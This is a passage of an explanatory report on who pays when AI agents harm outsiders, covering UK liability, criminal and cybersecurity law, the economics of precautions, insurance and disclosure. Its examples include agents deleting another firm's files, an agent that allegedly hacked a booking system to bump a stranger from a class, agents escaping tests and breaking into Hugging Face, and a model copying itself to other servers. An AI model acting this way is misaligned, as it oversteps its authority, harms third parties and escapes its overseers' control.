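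| Product that someone substantially modifies after supply | Unclear who is liable | Clearer rules on liability |

If the agent was defective, the individual could then claim the €1,500 from the provider without proving carelessness. The customer would probably still have no claim. Expressly extending the Act to mixed-use property implies that purely professional property will stay outside it.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate, so any new rules are unlikely to help someone whose files an agent deletes in 2027.

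### Do any cybersecurity laws protect outsiders?

The UK has no equivalent of the outward-facing requirement in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The UK's main cybersecurity rules protect a company's own services, devices or data.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must protect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital service providers | The systems that their own services rely on | In force |
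| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Would add data centres, managed IT service providers and critical suppliers | Systems that essential activities rely on | In the House of Lords in September 2026 |
| Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | Makers and sellers of connected consumer devices | The devices | In force since April 2024 |
| UK GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | That data | In force |

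The NIS Regulations require operators of essential services to limit the effect of incidents so that those services continue. Like the EU's NIS2 Directive, they do not list ordinary road haulage among the services they cover. Even if they covered the logistics firm, deleting a customer's forecasts would not stop the firm's lorries. The agent's provider might fall under the regulations as a cloud service, but its duty would again concern the security of the systems that run its own service.

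The Bill would widen this regime without clearly changing whom it protects. UK Parliament's record describes the Bill's subject as systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". An energy company that uses agents would have to protect its own supply from a hijacked agent, which would help its customers but not the owner of another database that the agent enters. ComplianceHub.Wiki reported in September that the Bill was entering its committee stage in the Lords, and predicted Royal Assent in late 2026 and little practical effect before about 2028.

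The 2022 Act comes closer to protecting strangers, but it covers devices such as cameras and smart speakers, not business software. Its rules bar manufacturers from shipping devices with universal default passwords. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Lunt and Samuel, 2026) also mentions its requirements on vulnerability disclosure and software updates. The password ban helps outsiders because attackers have used default passwords to take over thousands of devices and direct them at other people's websites, as in the Mirai attacks of 2016. Parliament could similarly ban giving agents unnecessary deletion rights by default.

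The security duty in the UK GDPR closely follows the EU version. If the logistics firm was processing the deleted files, the duty protects the individual, who has a right to compensation from the firm. It can also protect people who never chose the company. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined the outsourcing group Capita £14 million after hackers stole data about 6.6 million people, many of them members of pension schemes that Capita administered. Like the EU version, the duty does not protect the customer's forecasts.

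The government may also make a broader change. In the October 2026 budget it promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government. It is not yet clear whether ministers want to give victims a right to sue, impose statutory duties on software companies, or do both. The customer would benefit only from a right to sue that covers businesses and harm to other people's systems.

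### When is it a crime?

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 protects other people's computers directly, but a defendant must know that the access or act is unauthorised. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or prevent access to data, or who is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence under Section 3 is ten years.

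The manager's order fits section 3 because the manager wants the evidence gone and knows that the customer has never allowed the firm to delete anything. Under the Act, doing an act includes causing it to be done, so it doesn't matter that the agent carried out the deletion. The firm's permission to read the portal doesn't authorise the deletion either. In *Ex parte Allison* (1999), which concerned an employee who had looked up customer accounts without permission, the House of Lords held that authority to access some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The firm would be guilty only if the law attributed the manager's state of mind to it, which is more likely if the manager is senior.

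Unlike the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the UK Act gives victims no express right to sue. If the police and prosecutors take up the case and a manager is convicted, the criminal court can order the manager to pay compensation. This could be the cheapest way for the individual to recover €1,500.

If an attacker hijacks the agent, only the attacker commits the offence. Probably nobody does if the agent acts on its own, because the employee who asked it to clear the mismatches did not know that it would delete anything. Recklessness about the damage can be enough under section 3, but only if the person also knows that the act is unauthorised.

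The same requirement would probably protect a laboratory whose agents escape from a test. Even if an agent described an intrusion as unauthorised in its logs, English criminal law has no established way to treat a program's reasoning as a person's knowledge. Courts can, however, treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as knowing it. To use that rule, a prosecutor would have to show that staff suspected an intrusion into someone else's systems and chose not to check, which is much harder than showing that they responded slowly to warnings.

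Section 3A could apply to companies that supply agents, because it makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it to commit one of these crimes. A provider that knows only that some of its customers may be dishonest probably does not have that belief about any particular sale. The provider would be at greater legal risk if the logistics firm's customer reported the manager's deletions and the provider then sold the same manager another agent.

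## Which incentives make companies prevent the harm?

Most companies that use AI agents will never face any of these claims or prosecutions. The law protects people who are not their customers mainly by influencing how much companies spend on protecting them before any harm occurs. These outsiders cannot punish a careless company by taking their business elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes from the economic literature that liability therefore matters more for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers, whom market pressure already protects to some extent.

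### When is a precaution worth its cost?

In the standard economic model of accidents, the best rule is the one that minimises the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. Guido Calabresi, an American law professor and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell worked out mathematically how much care people take under different liability rules.

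These figures are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose the logistics firm can spend €15,000 a year on restricting and monitoring its purchasing agent. This precaution would reduce the agent's chance of causing the customer's €300,000 loss from 10% to 2% a year.

- Expected harm without the precaution: 10% × €300,000 = €30,000 a year
- Expected harm with the precaution: 2% × €300,000 = €6,000 a year
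- Expected harm prevented: €30,000 − €6,000 = €24,000 a year

The precaution costs €15,000 and prevents €24,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. American courts make the same comparison under *Carroll Towing*.

The firm's calculation is different because it pays only if the customer recovers compensation. Let q be the probability that a customer who suffers a loss is compensated. The customer may never learn whose agent was responsible, may fail to prove its case or may decide that suing costs too much. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. Few people would sue over a missed class, so q is close to zero in such cases.

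Under *strict liability*, the firm's expected cost is €30,000 × q without the precaution and €15,000 + €6,000 × q with it. The precaution saves the firm money when:

15,000 + 6,000q < 30,000q
15,000 < 24,000q
q > 62.5%

Under *negligence*, assume that taking the precaution is a full defence. The careless firm still expects to pay €30,000 × q, but the careful firm pays only for the precaution:

15,000 < 30,000q
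q > 50%

Negligence has the lower threshold because a firm that takes care avoids all its expected liability, including for the €6,000 of harm that the precaution does not prevent. If q is 55%, a firm facing strict liability would expect to pay €18,300 with the precaution and €16,500 without it, so it would not take the precaution. Under negligence, the precaution would reduce the firm's expected cost from €16,500 to €15,000, so the firm would take it.

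However, q is probably lower under negligence, because the claimant must also prove carelessness. Suppose the customer would recover in 64% of cases under strict liability, but could prove carelessness in only three-quarters of those. Then q would be 48% under negligence, and the firm would take the precaution only under strict liability. If a court treats the deleted forecasts as pure economic loss that the law does not cover, q is zero under either rule.

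### What does negligence law miss?

A careful firm still causes €6,000 of expected harm a year. Under a negligence rule it pays for none of that harm, so it has no reason to count it when deciding how much to use the agent. Economists distinguish the level of care from the level of activity. In Trout's driving example, care is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and activity is how many miles they drive.

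Suppose the purchasing agent saves the firm €4,000 a year after the cost of the precaution. The firm gains, but the customer bears an expected loss of €6,000, so together they are €2,000 worse off. Strict liability with full compensation would lead the firm to abandon the agent or keep it away from the customer's portal. Software is also easy to copy, and fifty such agents with the same precaution would cause €300,000 of expected harm a year without anyone being negligent.

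Negligence liability also gives companies little reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe. A court can check whether the agent had permission to delete records, but it can't easily check how attentively an employee read approval requests or how hard a model developer looked for destructive workarounds before release. Under strict liability, a company benefits from any precaution that reduces the compensation it expects to pay, whether or not a court would learn of it.

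Anat Lior, the law professor quoted earlier on self-driving cars, favours strict liability for now. Interviewed by Douglas for *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior compares AI to early cars that lacked seat belts and airbags, and expects negligence to make more sense once safety measures are established. Courts seem unlikely to change their approach soon. Douglas cites a July 2026 study of 559 US federal court opinions involving AI, which found that courts had mostly applied existing doctrines.

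In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that strict liability would often pay victims for losses their own insurance already covers, and that consumers would pay for this double coverage through higher prices. The objection is most persuasive for bodily injury, since many people have health insurance. A business that loses its forecasts may not be insured against that loss.

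A second problem is that a customer who always recovered its full loss would have little reason to take precautions of its own, such as removing the deletion rights that the firm's staff never needed. Reducing the award when the customer is partly at fault restores some of that incentive.

### When several companies could have prevented the harm

Other companies besides the firm can make the agent safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to the whole chain of companies behind an agent and warns that any company a liability rule leaves out will invest too little in prevention.

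Splitting losses between companies can also weaken their incentives to prevent harm. Suppose the provider could build the €15,000 precaution into the agent, and a strict liability rule splits every loss equally between the provider and the firm. The precaution would still prevent €24,000 of expected harm, but each company would save only €12,000, so neither would pay €15,000 for it. A negligence rule can avoid this problem because a company that takes due care owes nothing.

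*Joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the full compensation from any one of the liable companies, which can then try to recover the others' shares. The victim no longer bears the risk that one defendant is bankrupt, and wealthy companies have a reason to check whom they do business with. But when every company can pay, they still share the loss, so the provider's incentive to prevent the harm hardly changes.

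Juries may also divide fault in unexpected ways. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in written cases, one of which involved lost data. Each participant judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the company supplying the AI, the person using it and the AI system. About 36% blamed the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

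Some of the blame shifted to the victim or the user rather than the supplier in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. If a jury in the worked example shifted ten percentage points of fault to the customer, most US states would reduce the customer's compensation by €30,000.

The study proposes joint and several liability for those who supply or use generative AI without reasonable care. That would help when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, because courts deduct the victim's share first. The participants read short descriptions online and did not deliberate as a jury would. The study measured how people assign fault, so it gives only indirect evidence of how companies would respond.

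### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose the logistics firm has only €100,000 and is certain to face a strict liability claim after any deletion. The precaution reduces its expected payment from €10,000 to €2,000 a year. The firm will not spend €15,000 to save €8,000. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had more than €187,500 in assets.

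Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that must cover the full €300,000 will charge for the full risk, so a careless firm pays for that risk every year through its premium, even if it could never pay a claim itself. This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution and charges a lower premium if it has.

The best evidence on such a requirement comes from the oil and gas industry. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for drillers to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small firms' production fell and their environmental record improved substantially, partly because the worst of them left the market. Small drillers broke water protection rules less often in the two years after the law took effect in 2001 than in the two years before, while large drillers' record barely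 changed (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). A similar rule for AI agents might protect outsiders partly by making agents too expensive for the firms least able to control them.

The largest AI companies could easily pay for the customer's records, so the problem arises for them only with catastrophes. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a disaster would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. Weil and colleagues recommend wider use of punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, and suggest that insurers may need to cover liability for near misses.

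Suppose a company's AI agent escapes from a test and does €1 million of damage, but the same lapse had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a €50 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is €50 million, which a court could add to the compensation. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

Such awards face practical and legal obstacles. Nobody can measure the 1 in 1,000 chance reliably. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example would be fifty times the compensation. German law does not provide for punitive damages, and English courts allow them only in narrow categories of cases.

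Trout proposes requiring leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, which they might own together. He would not let a developer comply by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. In December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he listed as one risk a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

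### Do contracts move the cost to the right company?

If the companies can bargain cheaply, contracts can correct some mistakes in the law. Suppose the customer can sue only the logistics firm, but the same protection would cost the firm €15,000 and the provider €5,000. The firm should be willing to pay the provider to supply it. The provider, who is Calabresi's cheapest avoider, then takes the precaution even though the law placed the loss on the firm.

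This requires a firm that expects to be liable, understands the risk and can negotiate. Standard software contracts often leave little room for negotiation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that developers offer software "as-is" and disclaim all liability in terms that consumers cannot negotiate. Courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago.

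Contracts between businesses often cap liability instead, commonly at the fees paid over the previous year. If the firm pays €12,000 a year for the agent under such a cap, the provider would reimburse at most 4% of the €300,000. At a 10% yearly chance of loss, the provider's expected liability to the firm would be €1,200, too little to justify spending even €5,000 on prevention.

An *indemnity* is one party's promise to pay for claims against another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that contracts for generative AI already include such promises, and cites one that Microsoft made in 2023. That promise concerned copyright claims over what Microsoft's AI assistants produce, so it would not help a firm whose agent had deleted a customer's records. An indemnity for an agent's unauthorised actions would be more useful to outsiders, because it would give the provider a financial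 reason to restrict the agent's permissions.

The customer can also shift the cost through its own contract with the firm. It could limit the firm's agents to read-only access to the portal and require the firm to carry insurance for any damage. The individual whose files are on the portal cannot negotiate these terms.

### What do insurers cover in 2026?

Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered some harm from AI because the policies did not mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI". Douglas cites a report which found that silent AI makes up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk.

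American insurers are now preparing to exclude harm done by generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for it. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, the broadest one excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an even wider exclusion from the insurer Berkley, for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes.

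In July nobody knew how many insurers would adopt these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's, told Insurance Journal that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, said in the same article that an insurer that excludes too much may lose customers. In October the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

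The new exclusions might change little for the worked example. Verisk's standard general liability form has long stated that electronic data is not tangible property, so it would probably not have covered the deleted forecasts anyway. For lost data, the firm would normally rely on cyber or professional liability insurance. The exclusions matter more if an agent controlling a warehouse robot injures a visitor.

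Some insurers now sell cover designed for agents. Cowbell will offer a policy to US businesses from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It covers events in which an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval or is manipulated. It may pay for an investigation, the business's own financial losses and some claims by outsiders.

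That description fits both the hijacked purchasing agent and the one that deletes forecasts on its own. The announcement lists property damage among the claims the policy may cover, so it could again matter to the customer whether data counts as property. The policy probably would not cover harm the manager ordered, because companies generally cannot insure against harm they cause deliberately. It may also cover some fines and punitive damages where the law permits, which would make them less of a deterrent unless the insurer charges careless firms more.

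Insurers are cautious partly because many agents run on the same few models. A single flaw could lead thousands of agents to make the same mistake in one week. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that turns one defective product into thousands of identical claims.

### Do insurers make companies safer?

Insurance can make companies less careful, because they have less reason to prevent losses they no longer bear. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers counter it by making policyholders bear part of each loss, charging more for greater risks, monitoring policyholders and refusing cover to those without basic safeguards.

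Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would lose money when its monitoring failed, so it would have a good reason to monitor well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) similarly proposes that insurers audit companies' risk management and stress-test their safeguards.

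The most encouraging evidence in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) comes from cars. US insurers fund an institute that publishes car safety ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and the paper attributes much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is weaker. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it has done little to reduce companies' exposure to attacks. Companies rarely had to report incidents, so insurers lacked data. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. When ransomware claims rose sharply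 in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more optimistic. It credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Both accounts may be partly right. Insurers can spread a precaution that is simple, effective and easy to check, such as limiting an agent to read-only access to other companies' systems. They are less likely to know whether one model is more prone to destructive workarounds than another.

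Trout, who works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, also accepts that insurers do not always make companies safer. He thinks they are most likely to help when outsiders face rare, very large losses, because market pressure is weak and companies tend to underestimate the danger. Schwarcz and Wolff are most doubtful that insurers will help in those same cases, because insurers have little data on such losses and may be unable to pay for them.

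Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a California policy report, argues that insurance alone will not make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a court holds that the customer has no claim for its deleted forecasts, the firm's liability insurer owes nothing and has no reason to insist on read-only access.

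### Would more liability discourage useful agents?

Companies may respond to liability by making a product safer or by not selling it. The best evidence on this choice comes from medical devices. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden increase in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers for implants, comparing how innovation changed in affected and unaffected fields. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

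A model developer, like a polymer supplier, sells a component that other companies turn into products. If developers feared liability for every use, they might refuse to supply providers of riskier agents. But implants were a tiny market for large chemical companies, so they lost little by leaving it. A similar withdrawal is less likely for model developers because business agents are a central market for them.

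A second study by the same researchers covers 37 large groups of product liability lawsuits against 16 medical device firms. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their summary for the Cato Institute, reports that the defendants introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories during the litigation, which typically lasted around seven years. Product introductions recovered soon afterwards, and patenting did not slow. Large lawsuits therefore seem to delay new products more than they stop research.

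Liability can also encourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patenting fell after US states limited the liability of healthcare providers. One plausible explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment. By the same logic, a logistics firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes will want a better agent.

Bad publicity can have a similar effect. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) examines the aftermath of widely reported accidents in which medical scanners gave patients too much radiation. Manufacturers substantially increased their work on radiation safety compared with other features, according to the researchers' Brookings Institution summary, *Risk perception tort liability and emerging technologies*. The break-ins of 2026 may likewise push AI companies to work more on safety before any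 court rules on the break-ins.

The details of a liability rule can also distort what companies build. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if specialised agents were held to a higher standard of care than general-purpose ones, large developers might choose not to build them. That could leave outsiders worse off, because a specialised purchasing agent needs fewer permissions than a general-purpose agent.

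One answer to excessive caution is a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from some or all liability if it meets set conditions. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain data breach claims if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. A safe harbour for agents could help small firms that do not know what a court would expect of them. But it gives the firm a clear reason to take the €15,000 precaution only if the conditions include it. Otherwise, the firm can skip the precaution and keep its protection, even when everyone in the industry knows that the precaution works.

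### Does disclosure change behaviour?

US states adopted laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches at different times between 2002 and 2009. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used these differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

That result does not show how much companies improved their security. The laws can also work by prompting people to protect themselves, for example by closing accounts, as an earlier version of the study explains. The study also used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission as its data, and many victims never complain or don't know how a thief obtained their details.

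Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research by Aniket Kesari that separated the effects of different provisions. Laws that required companies to notify state regulators reduced reported identity theft by about 10%. Basic disclosure requirements and a right for victims to sue had only small effects. Laws that also required reports of low-risk breaches increased reported identity theft by 4%. A reporting rule for AI agents should therefore probably require companies to notify a regulator and exclude low-risk incidents.

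The fear of losing customers may be a weaker incentive than legislators hoped. In 2014 the retailer Home Depot disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million payment card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) analysed 20 weeks of card sales at 302 Home Depot stores. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a competing Lowe's store, where angry customers could switch more easily, with the 114 that were farther away. They found no evidence that revenue fell.

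The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10%, although the figures for customer visits allow for a fall of only about 5%. Customers who stayed with a shop after it lost their own card details seem even less likely to leave a logistics firm because its agent deleted a stranger's files.

All these results concern personal data and identity theft, not AI agents. The main lesson for AI agents is that disclosure can help victims even when companies do not fear it.

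Liability can also discourage disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that lawyers who oversee investigations of cyberattacks sometimes do not want the findings recorded, because a claimant could use them. Lawyers might likewise discourage companies from keeping an agent's logs. A limited safe harbour could prevent a company's report to a regulator from being used as evidence against it, while leaving the logs and other facts available to the victim. A wider one might encourage more reports, but would protect companies by withholding evidence from victims.

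### Liability, fines, prescribed controls and reporting

In a 1984 article, Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, while liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. The cost of running each system also matters.

| Tool | If the victim never learns who was responsible | If the company cannot pay | Main weakness |
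|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Fails | Fails without insurance | Can discourage useful products |
| Negligence | Fails | Fails without insurance | Ignores how much companies use agents, and care that courts cannot see |
| Fines | Work if the regulator finds the breach | Work only up to the company's assets | Do not compensate victims |
| Prescribed controls | Work if the regulator inspects | Work if the regulator can stop the agent | May become outdated |
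| Incident reporting | Helps if the company notices the harm | Still provides information | Does not prevent the first incident |

An agent's permissions are well suited to prescribed controls. A regulator can judge as well as the firm that a purchasing agent rarely needs to delete another company's records, and an inspector can check the setting quickly. If a rule required the €15,000 precaution and inspectors visited one firm in twenty each year, any fine above €300,000 would make compliance cheaper than the expected penalty (5% × €300,000 = €15,000). Firms would have this incentive even if no victim sued. The EU AI Act allows fines of that size, but it has no such rule for an ordinary purchasing agent.

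Training is better suited to liability. A model developer knows much more than a regulator about why its model works around restrictions, and can decide which remedy is cheapest. But liability will not produce enough research that benefits every company, such as a better defence against prompt injection. As a post published by the Institute for Law & AI explains, this is a public good problem, because a company that pays for such research gets only part of the benefit. Public funding would address that more directly.

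Reporting can strengthen the incentive that liability creates if the report reaches the victim. Suppose that, in the invented example, the customer wins 70% of the cases in which it knows whose agent deleted its records. If it finds out 40% of the time, q is 28%, and the firm has no financial reason to take the precaution under either liability rule. If a duty to tell the customer raised that 40% to 90%, q would be 63%, which is just enough to make the precaution worthwhile under strict liability and comfortably enough under negligence. A notice costs very little to send, but none of the EU's AI and cybersecurity laws clearly requires the logistics firm to send one to its customer.
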